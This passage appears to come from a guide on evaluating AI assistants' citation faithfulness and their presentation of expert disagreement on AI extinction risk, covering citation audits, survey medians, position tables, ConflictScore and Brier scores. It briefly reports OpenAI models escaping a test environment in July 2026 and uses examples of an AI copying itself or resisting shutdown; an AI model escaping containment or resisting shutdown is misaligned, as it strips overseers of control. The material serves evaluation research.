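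Stanford researchers built SourceCheckup, which automates the procedure for medicine. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), by members of the team, describes the early version. The system wrote 1,200 questions based on a reference work for doctors, a Reddit forum and the Mayo Clinic's patient pages. It then split five models' answers into statements and had GPT-4 check more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4's verdicts matched the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians agreed with each other.

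Up to 30% of the statements from the best of the five, GPT-4 with web search, had no support from any source in the answer, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. Long answers are much less likely to be fully supported. If each statement had a 70% chance of support, independently of the others, an answer with six statements would be fully supported only 12% of the time (0.7⁶). The test covered seven models by the time the team published its results in 2025. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises those results as showing that between 50% and 90% of a model's responses lacked full support. About 30% of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search were still unsupported.

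Even with web search, only 30% of GPT-4's answers to the Reddit questions were fully supported by their sources. It did much better on questions drawn from the professional and patient pages. Newcomers to AI risk will tend to ask questions the way people on Reddit do, so a test of neat questions from experts would probably overstate how well an assistant's sources support its answers.

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covered topics outside medicine and measured more than citations. The researchers based their eight measures on complaints they had collected earlier while watching people use AI search tools. In August 2025 they put 303 questions to nine public systems. Four were ordinary search assistants from OpenAI, Perplexity, Microsoft and You.com. The other five, from the same four companies and Google, were "deep research" modes, which search repeatedly and write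 a long report. The table gives the results for two of them.

| Measure | What it counts | Acceptable | GPT-5 Deep Research | Perplexity Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided answers | Debate answers without statements on both sides | Under 20% | 54.7% | 63.1% |
| Overconfident answers | One-sided answers in the most confident tone | Under 20% | 15.2% | 5.6% |
| Relevant statements | Statements that help to answer the question | 90% or more | 87.5% | 22.5% |
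| Uncited sources | Listed sources that no statement cites | Under 5% | 0% | 57.5% |
| Unsupported statements | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | Under 10% | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| Source necessity | Listed sources needed to support the relevant statements | 80% or more | 87.5% | 5.5% |
| Citation accuracy | As defined above | 90% or more | 79.1% | 58.0% |
| Citation thoroughness | Citation completeness, as defined above | 50% or more | 87.5% | 9.1% |

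By these standards, the sample answer's citation accuracy is borderline (50–90%) under either rule, and its share of unsupported statements is "problematic" (25% or more).

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues report citation accuracy of 40–80% across the systems, but their table gives 31.4% for GPT-5 with ordinary web search. Gemini's deep research mode has 50.3% in the table and 40.3% in the text. Perplexity's figures are also hard to reconcile. Its reports averaged about 30 statements and six citations, so an accuracy of 58% implies that three or four citations were accurate, yet almost none of the relevant statements had support. Perhaps a few unusual reports skewed the averages. Another weakness is that GPT-5 judged whether sources supported statements, and its decisions correlated at only 0.62 with people's in 100 checks.

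The figures for one-sidedness also need careful interpretation. The 168 debate questions were leading, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", so an assistant that only answered the question as asked would count as one-sided. But a single sentence supporting the other side was enough to pass. GPT-5 Deep Research still failed more than half the time, and Microsoft's Copilot failed in 94.8% of cases.

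### Measurements from 2026

Companies have since replaced the models in those tests. Onweller and colleagues tested 14 newer ones as research agents and scored each citation on whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and over 80% of the pages were relevant. But the rate at which the pages supported the facts ranged from only 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. The test was strict, since a fact failed if the page didn't mention it or left the matter uncertain. Still, a reader who checks only that a link opens a page on the right subject will miss most of these failures.

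Onweller and colleagues found that two models cited sources less accurately when they were allowed to search more. As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported the facts they were cited for fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though nearly all the links still worked. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts when they have too many pages to combine. An assistant's claim to have consulted many sources is therefore not a reason to trust it more.

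Hirsch and colleagues looked for the point where such errors enter. They studied three openly available research systems in which several AI agents pass material along: one searches, another writes notes, and an "orchestrator" assembles the report. The reports' citation recall was 58.7%, 28.5% and 7.1%. For each faulty sentence, the researchers compared what an agent wrote with what it had received, and worked backwards until they found the agent responsible. They distinguished four errors:

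- The agent writes something that its input doesn't support.
- It relies on input that had no citation.
- It uses cited input but drops the citation.
- It passes on only some of the citations that the sentence needs.

Agents that summarised one document at a time had error rates between 0.9% and 14.9%, but the rate was 62% when one system's search agent summarised several documents together. In that system, the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports, and about 70% of the orchestrator's errors concerned only the citations. Adding a sentence telling the orchestrator not to use information without a citation raised citation recall from about 65% to 70%. The samples were small, with 20 research tasks used to trace the errors and 50 to test the added instruction.

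An operator like AISafety.info could trace errors in the same way to choose the right remedy. If the model adds conclusions that the passages don't contain, the operator needs a better model or stricter instructions. If the answer is faithful to the passages but is missing links to them, readers can't check it, but the problem is easier to fix.

The answers that most people see also contain statements their sources don't support. *Does the Citation Matter?*, an audit of Google's AI summaries on health questions, estimates that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements it could check, with a plausible range of 45% to 69%. It also found that 20.8% of all statements were factual claims without a citation. One parent who asked about a child who had bumped their head got advice to keep the child awake, which appeared on none of the cited pages.

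Other researchers have found far fewer failures. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, cites an analysis of 98,020 claims in which about 11% lacked sufficient support. *Does the Citation Matter?* attributes part of the gap between the two results to that analysis's simpler, non-medical questions and different automated judge. A 2023 audit described in *Beyond fabrication* (2026) found full support for only about half of the sentences from AI search engines, but without a common set of questions and a common judge, nobody can tell whether assistants have improved since then. A tester comparing two assistants has to run both through the same procedure rather than use a published score for either one.

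The evidence conflicts on whether answers that are faithful to their sources are also more accurate. In the Google audit, the share of supported statements had no relationship with accuracy as judged by physicians' criteria, and summaries without any citations scored about as well as the rest. One explanation is that the model writes from memory and the links are added afterwards. By contrast, *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), which analyses chats donated by users, reports that unsupported claims were less factual. At least 15–20% of claims had no support in any page that the assistant had cited or found. These claims averaged 2.84 on the paper's factuality scale, against 3.47 for ChatGPT's claims that were supported by the link beside them.

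Both studies may be right, because the Google audit compared whole summaries and the study of donated chats compared single claims. The study of donated chats also used judges from the same company as each chatbot, which might favour that chatbot's tendencies. No rater can check the accuracy of a forecast about AI risk, and it would be unwise to treat a good faithfulness score as a substitute for that check.

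### The errors that matter most on AI risk

In a citation accuracy score, a misspelt job title counts as much as an invented catastrophe. Five kinds of error should be counted separately because they change what a reader believes about the danger. The answers and the last two sources in this table are invented.

| Error | The source | The answer |
|---|---|---|
| A condition disappears | Christiano gives 20% for most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI being built. | "Christiano gives a 20% chance that most humans will die." |
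| One person's view becomes the field's | Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. | "AI researchers put the chance above 10%." |
| A date disappears | Specialists gave a median of 3% in 2022. | "Specialists now put the risk at 3%." |
| A forum post becomes a finding | A LessWrong user argues that a capable AI would resist being switched off. | "Research has found that capable AI resists being switched off." |
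| A thought experiment becomes an event | An essay imagines an AI that copies itself to avoid being switched off. | "An AI copied itself to avoid being switched off." |

In every row the link would work and the page would be relevant, so only a rater who reads the source would notice.

Leaving out a condition can greatly change a probability. Suppose a researcher gives a 20% chance of catastrophe if powerful AI arrives by 2040, and a 50% chance that it arrives by then. The researcher's probability of catastrophe from AI that arrives by 2040 is then 10%, and an assistant that drops the "if" doubles it. SourceCheckup found a similar error in medicine, where a model recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for one type of defibrillator but cited a source that discussed only another type, which uses less energy.

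An assistant summarising a source can easily turn one person's view into the field's, because passages often use "we" or "researchers" without giving a number. The rater should check how many people hold the view in the source. Statement 2 of the sample answer contains a variant of this error. Its source does cover many researchers, but the assistant attributes to them an attitude they never expressed.

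A missing date matters even when the figure is correct, because a reader who doesn't know that the figure is from 2022 can't allow for what has changed since.

Citing forum posts from Stampy's collection can be reasonable, since some contain careful arguments by leading researchers. The word "found" is misleading, though, because it implies that somebody did an experiment or collected data. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) deals with a related problem by recording whether each piece of an answer is supported by a credible source or a non-credible one. On AI risk, raters from opposing sides would probably disagree about which sources are credible. They can agree more easily on whether a document is an experiment, a survey, a company report, a news article, an opinion or fiction, so the rating sheet should have a column for document type.

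The literature on AI risk is full of thought experiments, and an assistant might present one as a real event. Readers have less reason to doubt a story about an AI escaping now that OpenAI's models have got out of a test environment, in July 2026. The reverse error is also possible. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models report a document accurately when it conflicts with what they have learned. Claude Sonnet did so in 66.7% of cases when asked directly, but when it reasoned before answering, it often treated the document as a parody or a thought experiment. An assistant with this habit might present a company's report of a real break-in as a hypothetical, so a tester should include a few questions about surprising but well-documented events.

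### Faithful to the wrong documents

The assistant that reported a 4-metre levee was faithful to a report with a misprint. An assistant can also be faithful to its sources and still mislead readers if the whole collection is one-sided. If an operator chose only essays by people who expect catastrophe, an assistant could have a citation accuracy of 100% and still leave out everyone who disagrees. A collection of company press releases could produce the opposite bias with the same citation accuracy.

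Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, shows that worse sources can raise the share of a report's cited claims that are supported. A small model wrote short reports on 63 research questions taken from recent AI papers, using either the sources each paper had cited or whatever a search found. When the model saw 400 characters of each source, 36.7% of its cited claims were supported with the papers' own sources and 44.6% with the search results. Chaganti attributes this to the model attempting harder claims when given the papers' own sources, which it couldn't support from so little text. With 1,500 characters of each source, both figures were about 58%. The experiment covers only one small model, and an automated judge did the scoring.

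Chaganti therefore reports faithfulness together with coverage. Let *G* be the set of documents that a good answer should draw on, *R* the documents that the search retrieves, and *C* the documents that the answer cites. Then

|*C* ∩ *G*| / |*G*| = (|*R* ∩ *G*| / |*G*|) × (|*C* ∩ *G*| / |*R* ∩ *G*|).

The share of the needed documents that an answer cites equals the share that the search finds, called retrieval coverage or retrieval recall, multiplied by the share of those that the model uses. Multiplying this cited share by faithfulness gives what Chaganti calls trustworthy coverage. At 400 characters, trustworthy coverage was 22.5% with the right sources and 17.9% with the search results, the reverse of their ranking by faithfulness.

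In Chaganti's experiment, the collection contained every needed document by design. A real collection may lack some, which adds another factor. Suppose a tester lists ten documents that an answer to "Would a very capable AI resist being switched off?" should draw on. The collection holds six of them, the search finds four of the six, and the answer cites three of the four. The share cited is 6/10 × 4/6 × 3/4, or 30%, so trustworthy coverage is only 30% even if every statement is faithful. Each factor has a different remedy: adding documents, improving the search, or changing the model's instructions.

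The product of faithfulness and coverage can mislead when reported alone. An assistant that cites 30% of the needed documents and always represents them accurately gets the same score as one that cites all of them and misrepresents them 70% of the time, but the second is surely more dangerous to a reader who trusts it. A test report should therefore give faithfulness and coverage separately.

Suppose the tester's list has five documents, including the survey paper and the tournament report but not the Axios article. The sample answer cites two of the five, so its coverage is 40%. Its strict citation accuracy is 50%. Fixing statements 1 and 2 would raise its citation accuracy to 100% but leave its coverage at 40%.

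The list of needed documents is the hardest part to get right. Chaganti could take it from the papers' references, but no such list exists for a dispute about AI risk. As with the test questions, people from opposing sides have to draw it up beforehand, and the tester should report which documents are missing as well as how many. An answer that cites five of ten needed documents is far worse if the missing five are the only ones by sceptics. For Stampy, a tester can compare the list with the published collection, but for a general chatbot, the tester can usually compare it only with the documents that the answer cites.

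## Judging how expert disagreement is presented

Before collecting any answers, a tester needs a position table that lists the main expert positions on a question, who holds each one, and why. A list of needed documents can show that an answer left out the sceptics, but not that it cited them and misstated their views. Checking that both sides appear isn't enough either, because an answer can pass DeepTRACE's test of one-sidedness with a single sentence for the other side. For extinction risk, surveys are the place to start, because only surveys show how many experts hold a view.

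### The survey of AI researchers

Statement 1 of the sample answer takes its 5% from a survey that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part. Each participant got one of three versions of the extinction question, chosen at random.

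| The question asks for the probability of | Answers | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction, or an equally lasting and serious loss of power by humanity, as a result of AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same outcome, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same outcome from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The mean for the first version was 16.2%, more than three times the median of 5%, because a minority gave very high figures. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers to this version ranged from 0% to 70%. An assistant that reports only "5%" therefore leaves out how widely the respondents disagreed.

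The second version describes a narrower event than the first, since AI could also cause extinction while people stay in control of it, for instance as a weapon. A narrower event can't be more probable, yet the median doubled from 5% to 10%, probably because people answer in round numbers. The share giving 10% or more rose from 47% to 51%, which was enough to move the median to 10%. With groups of this size, chance alone could produce a difference of four points. Neither median is precise, so an assistant shouldn't make much of the gap between them.

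### Forecasters and famous names

The forecasting tournament ran from June to October 2022, and its organisers published the results in 2023. Grace and colleagues quote a median risk of extinction caused by AI by 2100 of 0.38% from 88 superforecasters and 3% from the AI experts. The experts' median is roughly eight times higher, but the size of the gap is uncertain because the 95% interval for their median runs from 0.49% to 10%. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives higher medians, 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts, but these are for extinction from any cause, and an assistant could easily misquote the 6% as the risk from AI.

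Newer surveys don't simply replace these figures. AI Impacts, which ran the researcher survey, repeated it in 2024, but its *FAQ* still lists the results as "coming soon". *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a newer panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, who estimated the chance that AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population. Those forecasts need their own entry in a position table because that event is different from extinction.

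Individual estimates get more attention than surveys. Besides Hinton's 10–20% and Hubinger's figure of over 10% within a decade, Axios mentions Elon Musk's estimate of up to 20%. It also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which needn't mean extinction.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists eight such people, from Hinton and Amodei up to Eliezer Yudkowsky (over 95%) and Roman Yampolskiy (99.9%). It warns that many experts don't give a time frame, so their figures are hard to compare. It also gives Paul Christiano's figure as 46%, while AISafety.info gives 20%, presumably because the 46% covers more outcomes than mass death. Everyone on the list gave at least 10%, but half of the surveyed researchers gave 5% or less. An assistant that relies on a list like this will make experts look more alarmed than they are.

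### Experts who reject the question

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Dietterich objects that many of the questions come "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required participants to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, which not every researcher expects. Dietterich also doubts that most participants analysed the risk carefully, and would rather fund research that analyses it properly.

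Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. Van Erven objects that it never specified how extinction would happen, and that such vague talk draws attention away from urgent existing problems.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies that at least one survey should find out whether researchers consider existential risk a concern. AI Impacts adds that governments can't avoid guessing, because any decision to speed up or regulate a technology rests on a guess about its effects. These are fair reasons to ask the question, but they don't answer Dietterich's point about the quality of the guesses. AI Impacts concedes that the forecasts are probably not very reliable.

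O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, did not use probabilities. In summer 2024 they asked researchers an open question about the one thing that worried them most about AI, and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4.0% named alignment and control, which some readers would count as the same worry. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

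O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the focus on long-term dangers. But it doesn't contradict the median of 5% in the other survey, because someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction may still worry more about misinformation. Many participants in the 2023 survey apparently held both views. Asked about the next thirty years, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

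### The position table

| Position on extinction from AI | Who holds it | Grounds | Note for raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few per cent | AI researchers (median 5%, 2023); AI experts in the tournament (3%, 2022) | The researcher survey asked for numbers, not reasons | The 5% includes permanent disempowerment |
| Well under 1% | Superforecasters (0.38%, 2022); Yann LeCun | To be taken from the tournament report and LeCun's own statements | The 0.38% is for extinction by 2100 |
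| 10% or more | 47% of surveyed researchers; Hinton; Hubinger | Hubinger: Anthropic has no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under control | Hubinger's figure is for the next decade |
| The probabilities are not worth much | Dietterich; O’Donovan and colleagues | People guess instead of analysing the risk, and the questions shape the answers | Not the same as a low estimate |
| Present harms come first | Van Erven; many researchers in the 2024 survey | Some harms are already happening, and talk of extinction distracts from them | Compatible with any probability |

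One person can belong in several rows. A researcher might give 5%, distrust the number and want governments to deal with misinformation first.

As with the test questions, people from opposing camps should contribute to the table. Each position's row should be checked by someone who holds that position, because opponents tend to state a view in its weakest form. The tester should also compare the rows with the latest International AI Safety Report, an evidence review written for governments by an international group of experts. The tester then dates the table and leaves it unchanged until every answer has been scored.

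### Who counts as an expert

The first three rows depend on whose estimates count. AI researchers know the technology but are not experts in forecasting, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. Superforecasters have good records on short-term questions, which may not help with a question about 2100.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. People who expect a catastrophe can conclude that low estimates come from ignorance, but the finding also fits the sceptics' reply that people who already fear a catastrophe are the ones who study safety.

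In the 2023 survey, the median answer varied little with how much thought participants had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had given it little or very little thought had a median of 5%, the same as the whole group, according to AI Impacts. Those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures. Anyone who wants to discard the uninformed majority's answers to this question should first check whether doing so would change the result.

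Track records don't settle the matter either. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, in a machine-written summary, reports that superforecasters in the tournament gave AI advances that later happened an average probability of 9.7%, while domain experts gave them 24.6%. This suggests that superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did. But the comparison includes only advances that happened, so a group that gave 90% to everything would have scored better than both. A fair comparison would also include forecasts of advances that didn't happen.

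The people who answer a survey may also differ from those who don't. Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. It tried to limit the bias by paying participants and by describing the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions on extinction.

Some bias remained. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes. People who had studied in Asia also took part less often, but they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told Scientific American that the survey had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. This omission may matter more than the response rate, since reminders can't reach people who aren't on the invitation list.

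The way respondents are selected can greatly affect the average estimate, as an extreme case shows. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard. Before the event began, their mean answer to an adapted version of the survey question was 50.5%, compared with the researchers' 16.2%.

Even response rates need checking, because they depend on who is counted as a respondent. O’Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 authors and report a response rate of 7.6%, while AI Impacts puts it at 4%. The first figure includes everyone who started the survey (7,595 people), and the second includes only the 4,260 whose answers were analyzed.

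Suppose an assistant combines the two tournament medians, which at least concern the same event and date. Equal weights give 1.7%. Giving superforecasters three times the weight of AI experts gives 1.0%, and the reverse gives 2.3%. Experts disagree about these weights for the same reasons they disagree about the risk, so asking them to choose the weights would not resolve the dispute.

A rater can still check whether an assistant discloses how it weighted expert opinions. An assistant that gives an average should also give the weights, and if its conclusion holds only under one camp's choice of experts, it must say so.

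### False balance and false consensus

False balance makes unequally supported positions look equal. The opposite error, *false consensus*, presents a disputed matter as agreed. An assistant that tries hard to avoid one can easily commit the other, so the right treatment depends on why the sources differ. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi et al., 2025) sorts conflicts between sources by the reason for the conflict. The examples below apply its categories to AI risk.

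| Why the sources differ | Example | What a good answer does |
|---|---|---|
| They describe different things | Christiano's 20% and 46% | Explains what each figure covers, without presenting a debate |
| One is out of date | Surveyed researchers' date for a 50% chance of machines that can do every task better: 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 | Gives the newer date first |
| One is wrong | The 69% that the persuasion chatbot invented | Leaves it out |
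| People disagree | Hinton's 10–20% and LeCun's near-zero estimate | Presents the dispute neutrally |

An assistant creates a false balance if it treats any of the first three as a debate, and a false consensus if it treats the last as settled. Cattan and colleagues tested this on 458 questions with real search results. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash handled only 36.2% of the conflicts of opinion correctly. Its errors included giving a single view and giving several but strongly favouring one. When the model first had to identify the kind of conflict, the figure rose to 73.3%. But on questions where the sources agreed, its score fell from 78.4% to 74.7%, perhaps because it had started wrongly identifying disputes. Companies have since released much better models, but the test's design is still useful.

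Three cases are hard even with these categories, and the first is a small minority with a careful argument. Yampolskiy's 99.9% is far above 70%, the top of the researchers' middle range, so presenting it and the median as "the two main views" would be false balance. Leaving it out would also be wrong, because an argument doesn't become weaker when few people accept it. The answer should make clear how small the camp is and still explain its reasoning. To decide which minority arguments deserve this, the tester can ask someone on the opposing side which ones need a reply.

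A majority may lack the relevant expertise. Suppose 900 of 1,000 researchers consider the risk negligible, but only 100 of the 1,000 have read the main arguments, and 60 of those 100 consider it serious. Then most researchers consider the risk negligible, but most of those who have read the arguments consider it serious. Reporting only one of these facts would mislead, so a good answer gives both and mentions that worried people may be more likely to read the arguments.

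In the third case, experts agree on the facts but not on what matters. Two researchers may both put the risk at 5%, while one finds that intolerable and the other thinks the expected benefits justify it. Saying that "experts disagree about how dangerous AI is" would misdescribe their dispute. The 2023 survey may reflect such differences. When asked what pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% of researchers chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress. The survey can't show how much of that split comes from values and how much from different forecasts.

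### Should an assistant report the spread?

Many people would tell an assistant to report only the spread of expert estimates. Nobody can show which estimate is right, so an assistant that picks one makes a choice the reader can't see or check. A rater can also check the reported spread against a source.

The objection to reporting the full range of estimates is that it rewards loud minorities. One person who announces 99.99% can change "0.4% to 70%" into "0.4% to 99.99%", which gives people who want attention for their view a reason to exaggerate. A full range may also contain no information. Kauk notes that answers to the researcher survey ran from 0% to 100%, the widest range the question allowed.

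The reply should report how the estimates are distributed instead of only the lowest and highest. If ten more people had joined the 1,321 researchers and all answered 99%, the median would have stayed at about 5%, and the top of the middle 90% would hardly have moved. A summary such as "Half gave 5% or more, and one in twenty gave 70% or more" includes the pessimists' estimates without letting them set the range.

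This works for surveys but not for lists of famous names, which aren't drawn from a defined group. It also can't correct for a survey of the wrong people, as the Harvard audience shows. A rater should give credit for a spread only if the answer makes clear whose estimates it covers.

### What 241 language models answered

Language models give much more similar answers than researchers do. On 6 November 2026, Kauk put the first version of the survey question, word for word, to models from 33 developers. Each model had to give a probability, a 90% confidence range for that probability, the most likely main cause from a list of four, and a short explanation. Kauk asked each model five times at every available reasoning level, without web search, and analysed the 241 models that gave usable answers and had complete records.

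| | AI researchers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,321 | 241 |
| Median | 5% | 10% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| Standard deviation, in percentage points | 23.0 | 4.6 |

Part of the narrow spread comes from averaging each model's five answers. Based on Kauk's consistency figures, single answers would have a standard deviation of around 6 points, still about a quarter of the researchers'.

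Newer models agreed more closely than older ones but didn't give higher estimates. Estimates did rise with price, from 7.0% for a typical model at the cheap end to 13.2% for one at the expensive end. More reasoning barely changed the estimates, though it raised the upper end of the models' ranges.

Loss of control over AI was the main cause in 88% of answers, competition between companies or countries in 10%, accidents inside organisations in 1%, and malicious use in almost none.

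These answers could create a consensus among the public that doesn't exist among experts. Someone who gets about 10% from each of three chatbots may mistake the answers for three independent opinions, although the models learned from much of the same text, including published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or similar sources. Kauk suggests that the 10% reflects an average of what people have written, shaped by how companies train their models. Even a correct average hides disagreement, since few readers would guess from "about 10%" that many researchers answered 0% and others 70%.

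The agreement on the cause may be even more misleading. In the 2024 survey, more than twice as many researchers worried about malicious use as about alignment and control, although that question wasn't about extinction. The four chatbots that Business Insider tested in September also treated misuse as more pressing than an attack by AI itself. The wording of Kauk's question may explain the difference. It includes permanent disempowerment, which fits loss of control better than it fits a biological weapon, and the models had to choose a single cause.

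Kauk's study has other limits. It used one English prompt and one service for reaching the models, and the question and its published results may have been in the training data. The prompt also demanded a number, which makes a numerical answer more likely. An assistant asked the same question in ordinary words on a public website, with search switched on, might describe the dispute without committing to a number. The study therefore can't show how often users receive a bare "10%", but it gives testers a good reason to check for such answers.

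### Measuring conflict between sources

A rater with fifty answers and ten sources for each may want software to find the claims that need attention. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, offer a method. A language model splits an answer into claims and compares every claim with every source separately. For each claim, let *D*⁺ be the set of sources that support it and *D*⁻ the set that contradict it. A claim is in conflict if neither set is empty. The method gives two scores, and lower is better for both:

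- ConflictScore-Count = claims in conflict / all claims.
- ConflictScore-Ratio = the average over all claims of |*D*⁻| / (|*D*⁺| + |*D*⁻|).

Here is an invented answer with three claims.

| Claim | Sources that support it | Sources that contradict it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A very capable AI would resist being switched off." | 3 | 1 | 0.25 |
| "No current method could prevent this." | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
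| "AI researchers answered a survey about extinction in 2023." | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the three claims are in conflict, so the count score is 0.67. The ratio score is (0.25 + 0.50 + 0) / 3 = 0.25. FActScore, an older measure, would give this answer a perfect 1.0. It pools the sources and accepts a claim if any of them supports it, so contradicting sources have no effect.

An assistant can lower its score by describing the conflict. All four sources would count as supporting the claim "Researchers disagree about whether a very capable AI would resist being switched off", because a source needs to support only part of a claim to count.

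Asking a model for balance helps less than one might expect. Liu and colleagues had three models write 100 short reports each from sources that contradicted one another. They used a plain prompt, one with a brief request to hedge and acknowledge conflicts, or one with detailed rules for doing so. The table gives the count scores.

| Model | Plain prompt | Brief request | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
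| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

The largest improvement was about two points out of 100, and Qwen3-32B scored lower with the detailed rules than with no request. The measure may partly explain these results. The detailed rules told models to attribute information, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the software then treated "A reports X; B reports Y" as two one-sided claims, even if the whole report was balanced. The adapted rating form rewards that kind of attribution, so the two methods could rank the same answers in opposite orders.

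The formulas also give misleading results in some cases. If every source contradicts a claim, *D*⁺ is empty, so the claim doesn't count as in conflict. The count score therefore ignores it, although the ratio score gives it 1, the worst possible score. If all the sources come from one camp, both scores can be a perfect 0. Because every source counts equally, one unreliable web page can put a well-established claim in conflict, which would push an assistant towards false balance. ConflictScore can therefore help a rater find suspicious claims, but it can't replace a position table that people wrote without looking at the assistant's sources.

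### Scoring the sample answer

For each row of the position table, an answer earns 2 points if it describes the position accurately, including who holds it, roughly how much support it has, and any grounds the table gives. It earns 1 point if it mentions the position but omits or distorts any of this, and 0 if it leaves the position out.

| Position | What the sample answer contains | Points |
|---|---|---|
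| A few per cent | Statement 1 gives the median but omits disempowerment and the spread | 1 |
| Well under 1% | Statement 4 mentions superforecasters' lower figures without giving them | 1 |
| 10% or more | Statement 3 gives Hinton's estimate without reasons or any sign of how many agree | 1 |
| The probabilities are not worth much | Nothing | 0 |
| Present harms come first | Nothing | 0 |

The total is 3 out of 10. A short answer can't cover every position in detail, so the tester should decide beforehand which rows are essential for the intended reader. Equal points per row don't mean that every position deserves equal space. An assistant would earn no extra points for giving Dietterich's objection as many words as the whole researcher survey.

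False consensus needs a separate check, because an answer could mention all five positions and then declare one settled. Statement 2, "Most experts therefore dismiss the risk", is the clearest case. Half of the researchers in the survey it cites put the risk at 5% or more, and 47% put it at 10% or more. In the same survey, 70% of those asked wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, which they would be unlikely to want if they dismissed the risk.

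The best evidence for statement 2 is that 55% of the researchers asked thought people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. But someone can believe that the public misunderstands AI and still consider the risk serious. The 3% figure from the 2024 survey doesn't justify the statement either, because it counts only researchers who named existential risk as their greatest worry. An accurate version would be: "In a 2023 survey, half of AI researchers put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 5% or more, but in a 2024 survey only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry."

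Statements 5 and 6 fail the same check, although they match the 241 models' answers, which gave loss of control as the main danger and a probability of about 10%. Statement 2 makes experts look less worried than they are and statement 6 presents one contested estimate as fact, but a rater who checked only whether the answer leaned towards alarm or reassurance might decide that these errors cancel out and call the answer balanced.

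## Judging stated probabilities and confidence

A rater can fault statement 6 of the sample answer, "The true probability is about 10%", without asking whether 10% is a good estimate or whether the assistant had reason to sound so sure. Weather forecasting has a standard test for both questions.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, is only one part of forecasting skill. The usual overall mark is the Brier score, the average squared gap between each stated probability *p* and its outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

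Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ(*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)².

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and anyone can get 0.25 by answering 50% to everything.

Suppose Ann gives 90% to each of ten events, and six of them happen. Each event that happens adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each one that doesn't adds 0.9² = 0.81, so Ann's score is 3.30/10 = 0.33. Ben gives 60% to each of the same events, and his score is (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36)/10 = 0.24.

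Ben is perfectly calibrated, but his probabilities don't help anyone tell which events will happen. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use the same example, a constant 60%, to separate calibration from *discrimination*, the ability to give higher probabilities to the things that turn out true. Cleo has both. She gives 80% to five of the events, four of which happen, and 40% to the other five, two of which happen.

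| Forecaster | Unavoidable part | Penalty for miscalibration | Credit for discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Ben | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Cleo | 0.24 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

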